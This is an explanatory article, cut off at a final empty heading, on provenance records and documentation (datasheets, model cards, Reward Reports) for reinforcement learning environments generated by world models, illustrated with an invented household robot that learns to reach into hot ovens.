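# Provenance Logging and Documentation of Generated Reinforcement Learning Environments

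## Training agents in generated environments

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts to score higher next time. For most of the field's history, people built the environments in which agents trained, such as mazes, video games and physics simulators. Developers now also have AI models generate environments, sometimes by the thousand, and often have other models set the tasks and give the scores. Provenance logging records which model made each environment, from what instructions, and how training used it, so that someone can later work out where an agent's behaviour came from.

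### Agents, environments and rewards

In a simple example, a simulated vacuum cleaner moves along a row of five tiles, one of them dirty. The cleaner is the *agent*. The row of tiles, together with the rules for what happens next, is the *environment*. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, here the number of its tile and whether that tile is dirty, and chooses an *action*: left, right or suck. The environment returns a new observation and a *reward*, such as −0.1 for every move and +1 for removing the dirt. One run from start to end is an *episode*, and the sequence of observations, actions and rewards in it is a *trajectory*. If the agent starts on tile 2 and the dirt is on tile 4, its best sequence of actions is right, right, suck, for a total reward of 0.8.

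An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

The agent learns only behavior that earns reward in its training episodes. If the dirt were always to the right of the starting tile during training, the agent could earn the maximum reward by going right until it met dirt. It would then also go right in rooms where the dirt is on the left, and fail. Explaining that failure requires knowing what the training floors looked like, which is easy to check when each floor has five tiles.

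### Three ways to generate an environment

A generated environment is one built by an algorithm or model rather than by hand. In the oldest method, a programmer writes one simulator with adjustable parameters, such as the number of rooms or the position of the oven, and a random number generator sets their values. The generator's starting number, its *seed*, determines everything it draws, so the same seed gives the same environment. In *SIMA 2*, for example, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) tested their game-playing agent on 50 Minecraft tasks with 15 seeds each, where each seed gave a different configuration of the world. POET, an algorithm from 2019, evolves the parameters of obstacle courses instead of drawing them at random.

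A language model can also write the environment as source code, as in the system OMNI-EPIC. A person can read and run the resulting environment program. A kitchen program, for example, has a line that sets the oven's temperature and perhaps another that subtracts points for touching it. *EmbodiedGen V2* (2026) describes a similar system that turns open-ended requests into 3D scenes for a physics simulator. Each scene stores its scale, its physical properties and the possible uses of its objects as explicit data, and people can edit the scene afterwards in plain language.

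The newest method dispenses with the simulator. A *world model* is a neural network that predicts what an agent will observe next, given what has happened and what the agent does. Google's *Ask a Techspert* credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularising the term. In the notation of the Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the prediction is

ô<sub>t+1</sub> = f<sub>θ</sub>(c, o<sub>≤t</sub>, a<sub>≤t</sub>)

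where c is the text that sets the scene, o and a are the observations and actions so far, and θ stands for the network's weights. The agent receives the predicted observation and acts on it, and both go back into the network as input for the next step. Repeating this step is all there is to the environment. Observations can be video frames or text. Either way, the kitchen has an oven only in the sense that the pictures or sentences keep showing one, and nobody can look up its temperature.

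World models have replaced hand-written simulators in some narrow settings. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) cites DIAMOND, a world model of Atari games that also served as the training environment for reinforcement learning agents. The self-driving car company Waymo (2026) built its driving simulator on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind.

### Learning inside simulated video

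Genie 3 generates a world from a text prompt that a user can move through in real time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the system runs at 24 frames per second at 720p, keeps a scene consistent for a few minutes, and has a visual memory of about one minute. It creates each frame from the description and the user's actions, without an explicit 3D model of the scene. It has no information about an agent's goals, so tasks and rewards have to come from another source.

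The SIMA Team supplied them with other models. SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller language models. The team trained it to play 3D games as a person does, by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Its initial training data were mostly recordings of human players. The team then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that came mainly from paid participants, and both stages took place outside Genie worlds.

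The team then had the agent practise on its own, in a loop that ran as follows in Genie 3:

1. Genie 3 generated a photorealistic world, and the agent attempted a task in it, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store.
2. A separate Gemini model watched the video of the attempt and scored it from 0 to 100 against a written rubric. The rubric covered whether the agent completed the task and whether it did so directly, without unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counted as success.
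3. The team trained the agent on its own scored attempts, and the loop began again.

People influenced this loop mainly through the rubric, whose wording the team adjusted until the scores matched human preferences on a small set of trajectories. In the full version of the method, another Gemini model sets tasks that the agent can probably carry out from its current situation, and it can use evaluation results to focus practice on weak skills. The team ran that version in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had never trained on. For Genie 3, they describe a set of tasks, mostly navigation, but don't say whether people or Gemini wrote them, a detail that is easy to leave out even in a careful paper.

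The agent practised only in urban worlds, and the team held back natural landscapes as a test. Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and the trained agent also beat its earlier version on most of the landscape tasks. The SIMA Team call this a first, preliminary example of an agent learning inside a universal world model. The same Gemini judge that supplied the reward also appears to have scored the Genie 3 gains, so its errors would carry over into them. In a stronger check, the team instructed the trained agent by hand in the game ASKA and watched how far it got. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

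Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, adds more models to the chain. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced it on 27 October 2026 in *Genie 4*. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit he gives for Genie 3. Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a prompt's goal into smaller steps, observes the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and revises the steps if the user asks for something unplanned. Another model, Gemini Omni, anchors the look and behaviour of the world, according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a multi-step plan and passes it to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation runs.

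Google DeepMind presents agent training as a future use of Genie 4, and at launch only selected testers had access. But the design already makes it harder to determine what produced a given world. Two people could enter the same prompt and get different events because a planning model wrote different captions halfway through.

### Learning inside simulated text

Many agents work entirely through text. They type commands, call software tools and read the responses, which a language model can generate. Qwen-AgentWorld, which Alibaba's Qwen Team released in June 2026, is a language model trained for this purpose on more than ten million recorded interactions. It imitates seven kinds of environment, including a command-line terminal, a search engine and an Android phone. If the agent submits a Python script, the model predicts the output or error message without running the script.

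In one experiment, the team reduced each of a small pool of real work sessions on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents, to a starting state and a user request. They varied both to get 4,000 simulated environments and generated a scoring rubric for every task. In another experiment, they built 1,000 fictional worlds with invented databases so that a search agent could not answer from memory. The table shows scores for 35-billion-parameter agents on tests outside the simulator.

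| Benchmark | Before training | Comparison run | Trained in Qwen-AgentWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval (everyday computer work) | 65.4 | 66.7, general-purpose model as simulator | 69.7 |
| QwenClawBench (the same) | 47.9 | 47.8, general-purpose model as simulator | 55.0 |
| Tool Decathlon (tool use across applications) | 32.4 | 31.5, simulator without special instructions | 36.1 |
| MCPMark (tool use in many steps) | 21.5 | 24.6, simulator without special instructions | 33.8 |
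| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 34.0 | 45.6, live search engine | 50.3 |

The comparison runs matter most for provenance. On the first two benchmarks, swapping the simulator for another model from the same company removed most or all of the gain. On the next two, the gain depended largely on written instructions to the simulator, such as to return errors or withhold intermediate results. A record containing only "trained in simulation" would omit both the simulator model and its instructions.

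The WideSearch experiment goes further, because it suggests that an instruction given to a simulator can become a habit in the agent trained there. The Qwen Team told the simulator to write search snippets that "tease information without fully answering", so that the agent would have to open whole pages. The agent opened about 2.5 pages per task at the start of training and 4.0 after training in the simulator. An agent trained on a live search engine, where snippets often sufficed, dropped to 1.5. The habit changed as expected from the instruction, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the simulator also invented facts while the other run used the real web. The Qwen Team wanted this habit and knew where to look for its source. An unwanted habit could form in the same way, and an investigator who had only the finished agent would have no instruction to read.

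### What a designer could inspect

Hand-built environments were never fully transparent to the people who trained agents in them. In its research environments, the SIMA Team could read the exact positions of objects and calculate whether the agent had lifted a cube. Commercial games do not generally expose such data, so the team wrote programs that looked for text on the screen and, where that failed, paid five people to rate each video. Still, a game's developer had the code and could open a level before any agent entered it, find the rule that governs fire, and change it.

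A Genie world has no such file. A Google researcher explains in *Ask a Techspert* that the model simulates everything, from spilled water to rain, without a game engine. Nobody can review the world in advance either, because most of its frames do not exist until the agent moves. Google DeepMind lists among Genie 4's limitations that visual details and object permanence can drift, more noticeably in longer runs, so the world can change without any event to explain it. For example, an oven that was on could be off when the camera turns back to it. The reward is no easier to inspect, since it comes from a model's judgement of a video rather than a formula.

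Developers accept this loss to gain variety and realism. A hand-built simulator contains only what people put into it, and a home robot will meet kitchens that no level designer thought of. Neural simulation loses the most of what an inspector needs, while parameterised levels and environment programs keep much of it because their rules can still be read.

### A robot that reaches into hot ovens

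The running example from here on is an invented company that trains an agent to control a household robot. A language model writes one million prompts, each describing a household scene, such as a kitchen or laundry room, and a task to do there. A world model turns each prompt into a two-minute episode, and a judge model scores the video. The company updates the world model twice along the way. The episodes last about 33,000 hours in total, which would take one person almost four years to watch nonstop, and nobody watches more than a few hundred of them.

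The finished robot does well in tests and goes on sale. Customers then report that it reaches into hot ovens without turning them off first or waiting. It has burned its gripper and dropped a scalding dish near a child.

The habit could have come from the prompts, if the language model often produced scenes of fresh baking that called for the tray "right now". It could also have come from one version of the generator. After the second update, the world model might have drawn hot ovens without glow or steam and shown a gripper coming out unharmed. The reward may also have contributed, since a rubric that marks down unnecessary actions, as SIMA 2's did, could take points from a robot that stops to look for an oven glove. These causes can combine, and the habit may predate the million worlds if the agent first learned from video games in which fire does no damage.

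Each explanation requires a different repair. The company could delete a batch of prompts, go back to an earlier world model, or rewrite the rubric, and the wrong choice would waste a training run and leave the robot as dangerous as before. If one world in 500 contained a hot oven, there would be 2,000 relevant episodes, or about 67 hours of video. A small team could watch them in a week, but only if they knew which episodes they were.

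## What a provenance record has to contain

To repair the household robot, the company has to find the episodes with hot ovens and work out what taught the robot to reach inside. This requires a provenance record for each episode, which stores where the episode came from and how it was used in training. Most of the necessary fields follow from how a world model produces an episode.

### From one generated frame to a recipe

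A world model computes its next observation as

o<sub>t+1</sub> = f(h<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, c, ε<sub>t</sub>; θ)

with h for the history so far, a for the latest action, c for the prompt, ε for random noise and θ for the weights. The noise is there because many video world models are diffusion models, which start from an array of random numbers and turn it into pictures by removing noise in small steps. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, describe a common setup in which all the randomness sits in that starting array. The same history, actions and starting noise then always give the same video. The array has about a million numbers in the driving model they used, but nobody needs to store them, because a random number generator can produce them all from one seed.

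The record doesn't need to store the history either, only the recipe. Anyone who can compute the first observation can compute the second from it, and so on to the end of the episode.

The recipe includes the full prompt and any starting image. It identifies the weights by a hash, a short string that a program calculates from the contents of a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so it can distinguish two different files that are both named "kitchen-world-v2". The recipe also includes the actions, since agents usually choose them partly at random. The recorded actions can then be replayed without running the agent.

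The function f also covers the code around the network, including sampler settings such as the number of noise-removal steps. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026), a design for language models with external memories and skills, says that a reproducible setup has to fix the tokenizer, the codec and the stopping rules, among other things, as well as the weights. World models have counterparts to these, such as the decoder that turns internal numbers into pixels. The paper also warns that going back to the old files does not guarantee identical output on different hardware and software, so the recipe needs the software versions and the type of chip too. Developers have to test whether even a complete recipe regenerates an episode exactly.

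### Rewards, checkpoints and updates

A recipe describes a world and what the agent did there. What the agent learned also depends on the reward and the training algorithm.

The record should show how each reward was computed, as well as its value. For a judge like SIMA 2's, it should hold the judge model's version, the rubric text, the raw score out of 100 and the success threshold. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends one log line per episode with a version number for the reward code and another for the parser, the program that extracts an agent's tool calls from its raw text. If either program changes in April, a score of 0.8 from March and one from May may not measure the same thing.

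The record should also name the checkpoint that acted, because agents often collect experience with slightly older weights than the ones in training. Many algorithms correct for the difference by giving each action the weight

ρ = π<sub>θ</sub>(a | h) / μ(a | h)

where μ is the probability with which the acting checkpoint chose the action and π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability under the current weights. If the current policy would choose the action twice as often, ρ is 2. The training method *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) stores μ with each trajectory. Recomputing it later can give a different value, because the software that runs the agent and the software that trains it may already disagree slightly. Finally, the record needs the number of each training update that used the episode.

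### Four levels of record

Developers can keep some of these fields without the others. The table sorts the fields into four levels by the questions the robot's investigators could answer with them.

| Level | Contents | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which generator made the episode, by hash | Which episodes came from the world model after its second update? |
| Recipe | Identity, plus prompt, seed, settings, actions, software and hardware | Which prompts asked for fresh baking? What does the older world model draw for the same prompt? |
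| Experience log | The observations, actions and rewards themselves | Did the ovens glow? Did the gripper come out unharmed? |
| Learning record | Judge and score, acting checkpoint, filtering, updates | Did training favour reaching into the oven? Did the robot already do it before these episodes? |

If replay works, a recipe can replace the stored video. A record that includes the video must still include the recipe, because the video doesn't show the seed or the full prompt.

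Existing projects cover different parts of the table. *SEAL* (2026), a method for training agents that use software tools, records the random seed, starting checkpoint, code version and configuration of every training run. These records link a published score to the run that produced it, but they don't document single episodes. rbalestr-lab's *Source code for stable_worldmodel.world*, part of a library for research on world models, saves an experience log with one row per step, containing the episode and step numbers, the image, the action, the reward and the type of policy. The software accepts a seed and derives a new one from it for each episode, but the documented columns don't include the seed, and a policy type such as "random" doesn't identify a checkpoint. The software saves the images as JPEG files, and JPEG compression can alter details.

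Learning records are rarer. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes one for agents that learned two classic control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart. The experimenters kept a ledger of updates and linked their log entries with hashes. After training, they checked the ledger and the hash links and replayed the environments. Each agent trained for only 300 episodes, in simulators far simpler than a generated kitchen.

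### One record from the household robot

A full record for one of the company's million episodes might look like this, with every value invented.

| Level | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | World model | Weights hash 7c1e…94, in use since the second update |
| Identity | Prompt writer | Language model, hash e05b…3a, instruction file 12 |
| Recipe | Prompt | "A narrow kitchen. Rolls have just finished baking. Bring the tray to the table right now." |
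| Recipe | Seed and sampler | 5520913; 8 noise-removal steps |
| Recipe | Actions | 2,880 gripper movements, 24 per second, in metres from the gripper's position before each movement |
| Recipe | Software and hardware | Hash of the full software image; chip model |
| Experience log | Video and rewards | Two-minute file, with its own hash |
| Learning record | Acting checkpoint | 3,110 |
| Learning record | Judge | Hash 20fd…6b, rubric 4, score 88, threshold 50 |
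| Learning record | Use in training | Passed the filter; used in updates 3,114 and 3,162 |

The investigators could search the prompts for ovens and baking, watch the matching videos, and sort the judge's scores by world-model version. If reaching into a hot oven typically scored 40 before the second update and 85 after it, the update would be the most likely cause. But if the company had introduced rubric 4 on the same day, the scores alone couldn't show which change was responsible. A text search would also miss any ovens the world model added without being prompted to, so the investigators would need the videos or a replay to find those.

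### Worlds that change while the agent is in them

The formula has a single prompt c, but some worlds receive new instructions as they run. A Genie 3 user can type in an event during an episode, such as a change of weather or a new character, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter suggest using these events as "what if" scenarios for training agents. The record of the episode therefore needs a list of prompts, each with the step at which it took effect. The list can also help explain why an oven vanishes, since Hadsell and colleagues say that repeated complex edits are one of the conditions under which Genie 4's scenes drift.

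Another model often writes the new instructions, as Gemini does for Genie 4. The task setter in *SIMA 2* can also change the agent's task partway through an episode. The simplest solution is to save every caption or task this helper model produced, with its step number, and treat it as part of the prompt. A replay then works without the helper. But if the helper repeatedly instructed the robot to hurry, explaining why would require knowing the helper's version and the instructions it was given.

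A helper can also change the noise. In the system that Seo and colleagues built, a person describes an event, such as coffee beans spilling. The world model generates a video, and a second model estimates whether the event occurs in it. The system then adjusts the starting noise to make the event more likely and repeats the process. A further term keeps the noise statistically close to ordinary noise so that the video stays plausible. Developers have good reason to adopt this method, because it raised the share of possible failures that the researchers detected from 54% to 94%, and using it to choose safer actions raised a robot policy's success rate from 39% to 71%. But the original seed no longer determines the video, so the record has to contain either the adjusted noise or everything needed to repeat the adjustment, including the second model's version.

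### Generators that change without notice

A company that rents its generator over the internet can't hash the model's weights, because it never has the file. It has only the model's name, and the provider can serve a different model under the same name.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that offer their own AI models. All nine use versioned names, but only two publish a list of which exact version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one in the published safety tests. Setting a seed reduces variation within one version but doesn't affect how long the provider keeps that version running. *Grounded Inference* (2026) adds that a provider's system may override the seed when it handles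 many requests at once.

A customer can still record what it sent and received. *LeakBench* (2026), a test for cheating by AI agents that build medical prediction models, logs the model it requested, the identifier that came back and the time of each call, and it can keep the exact bytes of the request. It flags any mismatch between the requested model and the returned identifier. A match is only weak evidence that the requested model ran, because the provider supplies the identifier. With a generator like this, the recipe lacks information that the customer can't supply, and the experience log becomes the only dependable record of what the agent saw.

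Providers could close the gap. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available.

### Episodes that training discarded or used late

Many systems generate far more episodes than they train on. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), each round of training began with 3,000 imagined robot episodes. One filter kept episodes with a task-progress score above 0.8, and another removed episodes whose video did not match the robot's actions closely enough. *VLAW* (2026) uses a learned reward model to keep only successful episodes.

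A record should keep at least the recipe, the score and the reason for rejection of each discarded episode, even though the agent never learned from these episodes directly. Suppose the filter discarded every episode in which the household robot's gripper burned, because the robot then dropped the tray and failed the task. The robot would have trained only on hot ovens that did no harm. Deleting the discarded episodes could destroy the best evidence that the generator had also produced harmful ovens, since the surviving episodes would give no hint of them. The reason for rejection may also have nothing to do with an episode's content. For example, the training system in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) can drop a whole group of attempts at one task because a single attempt came from weights that were too old.

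The same system can pause a long episode, install new weights and let the agent continue, so several checkpoints can act in one episode. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) records the policy version v for every token, the unit of text a language model produces at each step. If update j uses the episode, a token's lag is j − v. For example, if version 100 wrote the first half of an answer, version 104 wrote the second, and update 130 used both, the lags are 30 and 26. *DORA* (2026) keeps old versions running until their episodes finish, so a record needs only one checkpoint per episode. A general format has to allow a list of checkpoints with the steps each controlled, and a list of updates, since training may use the same episode again much later.

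### Why an action needs its units

A field can hold the right numbers and still mislead. Apon, Hasan and Rahman (2026), in *Was the Model Given the Right Action?*, audited the public code of Navigation World Models, a system that predicts what a moving robot's camera will see. The code for training the model and the code for generating its test videos turned the same robot movement into different numbers, in three ways:

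- Training described each movement relative to the direction the robot faced at that moment, while the test code used the direction it faced at the start of the clip. After a left turn of 90 degrees, one metre straight ahead therefore reached the model as one metre to the left.
- Training rescaled each forward distance and subtracted one third. The test code made the subtraction for the first movement only. The original paper on the model doesn't mention the subtraction.
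- Training kept every change of heading between −180 and 180 degrees. In the test code, the value could jump by a full turn.

Correcting the numbers without retraining the model reduced the average visual error by 42% over 150 clips of 16 seconds. In another test, the researchers generated five futures per clip, one from the robot's real actions and four from actions from other runs. The future from the real actions came closest to the recorded image in 15 of 50 clips before the correction and in 40 after it.

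Correcting only the subtraction made the predictions worse than leaving all three errors in place. An investigator who knew one convention and guessed the others could therefore get a worse replay than someone who changed nothing. A quick test might not reveal the problem, because the two versions of the code agree on the first movement.

Apon and colleagues looked at 40 other public code repositories and found mismatches in five of the 26 they could test. In one of the five, a project called LCVN, an agent learns inside a world model that receives each action one row too early. They couldn't measure the harm because LCVN's trained model isn't public. Their evidence on errors comes mostly from one model and one outdoor dataset. The correction made little difference on two other datasets, where the model's predictions hardly changed with the actions, and they did not find that it improved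 a robot's decisions.

Based on the audit, an "actions" field in a provenance record is incomplete unless it gives the unit, reference direction, scaling, treatment of angles and timing, or else the exact version of the code that prepared the numbers. For timing, for example, rbalestr-lab documents that the action in one row leads to the image in the next.

### Watermarks and interpretability

Watermarking is different from provenance logging. Google adds an invisible watermark, SynthID, to all of Genie 4's video and audio so that software can later identify them as AI-generated. The robot company already knows that all of its million videos are AI-generated. It needs to know what differs between them, such as their prompts and world-model versions.

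Interpretability research examines a trained network's internal calculations to explain its behaviour. It might find the part of the robot's network that becomes active before the gripper enters the oven without identifying the episodes that trained that part. The research also depends on the identity level of a record, because researchers need to know which version of a model they examined. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that they can't assume a new version behaves like the old one.

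## Datasheets, model cards and reward reports

Software can store a provenance record for each of the household robot's million episodes. The records would show that the company changed its world model partway through training, but someone has to write down why, and what the staff expected to happen. AI researchers have proposed several standard documents for this purpose. Datasheets describe a dataset, model cards describe a trained model, and Reward Reports describe a system that keeps changing.

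### Datasheets for datasets

Makers of electronic components publish a datasheet for each part, with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that the creators of a dataset do the same. Their questions follow the stages of a dataset's life:

- *Motivation:* Who created the dataset, who paid for it, and for what purpose?
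- *Composition:* What does each item represent, how many are there, and are they a sample of something larger?
- *Collection process:* How did the creators obtain the data, and how did they check that the method worked?
- *Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling:* What did they change or remove, and did they keep the raw data?
- *Uses:* Which tasks suit the dataset, and which should people avoid?
- *Distribution:* Who can get it, and under what licence?
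- *Maintenance:* Who corrects errors, and will old versions stay available?

The answers in a datasheet help other people decide whether to use the dataset. Writing them is also meant to make the dataset's creators think, so Gebru and colleagues advise reading every question before collecting any data, while the plan can still change. They oppose automating the process for the same reason.

"Datasheets for Datasets" says that datasheets are not meant for tracking provenance or versions, or as proof of what a dataset contains. A new version of a dataset needs a new datasheet. The paper concedes that constantly changing data would need different questions, and suggests, for example, giving the number of items per second instead of a total.

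### Model cards

A model card is a one- to two-page summary of a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

The main idea of a model card is to report performance separately for different groups and conditions. The example card for a smile detector shows that when the model labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which an overall average would hide. A card for the household robot could compare its performance in kitchens with hot and cold ovens. That comparison might have exposed the habit before the robot went on sale, if someone had thought to test hot ovens.

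The section on training data requires less detail. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a company may be unable to share details, and in that case ask only for basic facts about how the data are distributed across groups. A model card can therefore describe a model's undesirable behavior well without indicating where it came from.

Both documents are meant for something that stays the same long enough to describe, either a completed dataset or one version of a model. The robot company has no completed dataset until training ends, and the robot's own actions help create it.

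### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, designed a document for systems that learn from feedback, to be revised for as long as the system runs. They distinguish three kinds of feedback:

- *Control feedback* runs from what the agent observes to what it does. The robot sees a tray tilt and levels its gripper. Its policy stays the same.
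- *Behaviour feedback* runs from the collected data to the policy. The judge scores an episode, and training changes the robot's weights.
- *Exogenous feedback* occurs when the system changes the world around it. Families who own the robot might start leaving hot trays in the oven for it to unload, so that it meets more hot ovens than anyone planned for.

Gilbert and colleagues argue that designers can't predict all exogenous feedback or build it into the reward, so they have to keep monitoring the system and revising the reward report. The table lists the reward report's six sections, with a short invented draft for the robot.

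| Section | What it covers | Draft for the household robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System details | Who runs the system, when the reward is in use, whom to contact | Home-robot team; training from January to June |
| 2. Optimization intent | The goal and the reasons for using learning; metrics in the reward; other metrics that people monitor; known failures | Fetch and carry in homes, because nobody can program for every kitchen. Reward: the judge's score. Also monitored: collisions and dropped objects |
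| 3. Institutional interface | Whose work the system takes over, whom it affects, how people can get explanations or contest its actions | Affects owners, children and guests. Owners can report incidents in an app. The robot gives no explanations |
| 4. Implementation | Reward, environment, measurement, algorithm, data flow, limitations, and engineering tricks with a large effect | A language model writes prompts, a world model draws two-minute episodes, a judge scores them, and a filter keeps scores of 50 or more |
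| 5. Evaluation | Test conditions, results, how well they predict real use, required standards | 2,000 generated homes and 12 real kitchens, all with cold ovens |
| 6. System maintenance | Reporting schedule, update triggers, changelog | Monthly, and after any injury, new world model or new rubric |

Update triggers are events that require a revision ahead of schedule. Gilbert and colleagues give the examples of a safety metric that crosses a set threshold and a group of affected people with the power to demand an audit. The changelog lists each update, its date, the reason for it and what the designers learned. Two entries for the robot might run as follows:

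- *Version 0.3, 12 March.* The team replaced the world model for the second time, starting with training update 2,400. Objects had flickered in the old version. The team expected steadier pictures and unchanged scores, and compared 50 living-room videos from before and after.
- *Version 0.4, 2 April.* The team introduced rubric 4, starting with training update 2,800. The robot had often stopped for no visible reason, so the new rubric takes off up to 20 points for pauses. The team expected shorter episodes and would return to rubric 3 if collisions increased.

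The provenance records already let the investigators tell the effects of the two changes apart by date. The changelog also shows that the team expected no change in scores in March and had looked only at living rooms. Heat doesn't appear in either entry or in the list of monitored metrics. Filling in the form wouldn't have alerted the team to a danger nobody had thought of, but it would have left a clear record of the omission.

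Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the same use of a changelog with an invented deployment of Project Flow, a system that advises self-driving cars near a Californian freeway exit to smooth traffic. In version 0.4, officials note that the system hinders diesel vehicles and begin monitoring diesel traffic. Two versions later, residents complain about diesel vehicles in their streets, and the officials find the explanation in the earlier entries. The example makes the changelog's purpose clear but isn't evidence that the method works, because the problem and its solution are both fictional.

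### Reports on real systems

BlenderBot 3 was a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with user feedback. Gilbert and colleagues wrote a Reward Report on it from public documents, with help from Meta's team. They warned that the feedback might reflect only the best and worst replies, because users gave a thumbs-up to only about 4% of messages from the largest version and marked about 1% as off-topic. They also recommended that designers write down their expectations before each change and compare them with the results afterwards.

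Other parts of the report lacked detail. Meta had not published how often it would retrain the chatbot, and it was unclear how the company would weigh users' feedback against the paid labels from the original training. The fields on measurement and engineering tricks were blank. Meta's team had not specified what would trigger an update, and by January 2023 the changelog had no updates to list.

The report on MuZero has larger gaps. MuZero is a Google DeepMind system that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by building an internal model of each game. The reward was easy to describe because it came from winning. The report has little on how the system collected and used its training data beyond the statement "Data flow is not well documented". The entry for engineering tricks is "Not documented", and the changelog reads "N/A", although the report also covers MuZero's predecessors AlphaGo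 and AlphaZero.

An investigator tracing a model's habit back to its training would need those fields, but outsiders could not fill them in. Outsiders can document more when developers have published more. Gilbert and colleagues compiled 13 changelog entries covering 1997 to 2015 for MovieLens, a film recommendation site, because the site's researchers had already written its history.

### Would a series of model cards do the same job?

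A developer could simply write a new model card for every version. Gilbert and colleagues give three reasons why that would not be enough to hold developers accountable:

1. The effects of a deployed system change over time, and one update can undo the benefits of another.
2. Model cards don't record why the designers chose a learning algorithm, what they expected from it, or what evidence would change their minds.
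3. People use a model through an interface that can stay the same while the model behind it changes.

The first premise is true, but model cards can capture part of the change. Mitchell and colleagues recommend updating the card with each release, and give the example of a model that rates the toxicity of comments. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" or "lesbian", and version 5's performance was more even. Comparing the two sets of results reveals this improvement, but not effects outside the test data, such as traffic moving into a residential street.

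The second premise is the strongest. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to explain their metrics and test data, but none of the nine sections in their model card format calls for a prediction of what training will do. They also invite developers to adapt the format, so a developer could add that question to a model card. The premise therefore supports recording expectations, whether in a model card or another document.

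The third premise is also true, as Abraham and Bucknall's findings on silent model updates confirm, but it counts equally against Reward Reports, because a provider that replaces a model without issuing a new card can also leave the report's changelog empty.

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) makes a further argument, more relevant to generated environments, that separate cards for each part of a system would not explain a failure of the whole. Its example is BlenderBot 3, which combined many models. The classifier that identified hostile users depended on user feedback, ratings by paid workers and several safety classifiers. Similarly, a card for the robot company's world model could accurately report realistic kitchens, and a card for the judge could accurately report close agreement with human raters. The robot would still learn to reach into hot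 ovens if the judge recognised heat only by a glow that the world model didn't draw.

Mehta and colleagues also concede that Reward Reports do not track a system's performance on key metrics over time, which a series of model cards can do. Developers therefore have reason to use both, and the Reward Report template suggests model cards as a source for its evaluation section.

### Describing a million environments

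In the Reward Report template, designers describe "the environment" by its states, observations and actions. For Go, one sentence about the rules is almost enough. Developers can also name each environment if there are only a few hundred. *RLVE* (2025), for example, lists the members of training collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments for language models. The robot company has a million worlds that share a format for observations and actions but differ in content, and none has a stored state that anyone could describe.

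Many of the existing questions still work, some of them better than their authors could have planned.

| Question | Origin | Answer for generated worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Does the dataset rely on outside resources, and will they stay constant? | Datasheet | Fits very well. The resources are the prompt writer, world model and judge, and the developer can identify each by hash or admit that a provider may replace it |
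| Is the dataset a sample of a larger set, and is it representative? | Datasheet | Fits in part. The larger set is everything the generator could produce, which nobody can list, but the developer can explain how it chose prompts |
| Did the creators keep the raw data? | Datasheet | Fits, and should include the episodes that training discarded |
| How are important factors distributed in the training data? | Model card | Fits, but somebody has to count the hot ovens in the videos |
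| What are the states, observations and actions? | Reward Report | Covers the shared format but not what the worlds contain |
| How well do the tests predict real use? | Reward Report | Fits, and matters more than for a board game, where the simulator and the real game are the same |

The largest addition would be a description of the generator and the range of worlds it produced, which could form the core of an environment card. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) classifies more than 200 well-known environments by features such as the number of agents, how much they can observe, the available actions, the form of the reward and the abilities required. A developer could label generated worlds in the same way and publish the totals for each label at each stage of training. Separating the stages matters when a task setter adapts to the agent, as in SIMA 2, because the mix of tasks changes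 as the agent improves.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends an "environment contract" that specifies the possible actions and their limits. In its example, the environment returns both the action the agent proposed and the one that was carried out. If safety software stops a robot's gripper just short of a hot oven, for instance, the trajectory needs both actions to show that the agent didn't choose to stop.

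*Evaluation Cards* (2026) links a written summary of a model's test results to the prompts, outputs, scores and settings of each run. It covers tests rather than training, but an environment card could link to provenance records in the same way.

The card should also state how many worlds people inspected and how they chose them, because "We reviewed a sample and found no hazards" means little without the sample size. If one world in 500 contains a hot oven, the chance that *n* randomly chosen episodes contain none is (499/500)<sup>n</sup>. A careful reviewer who watches 300 episodes therefore has a 55% chance of seeing no hot oven. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the company would have to watch about 1,500 episodes, or 50 hours of video.

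### How much documentation developers write

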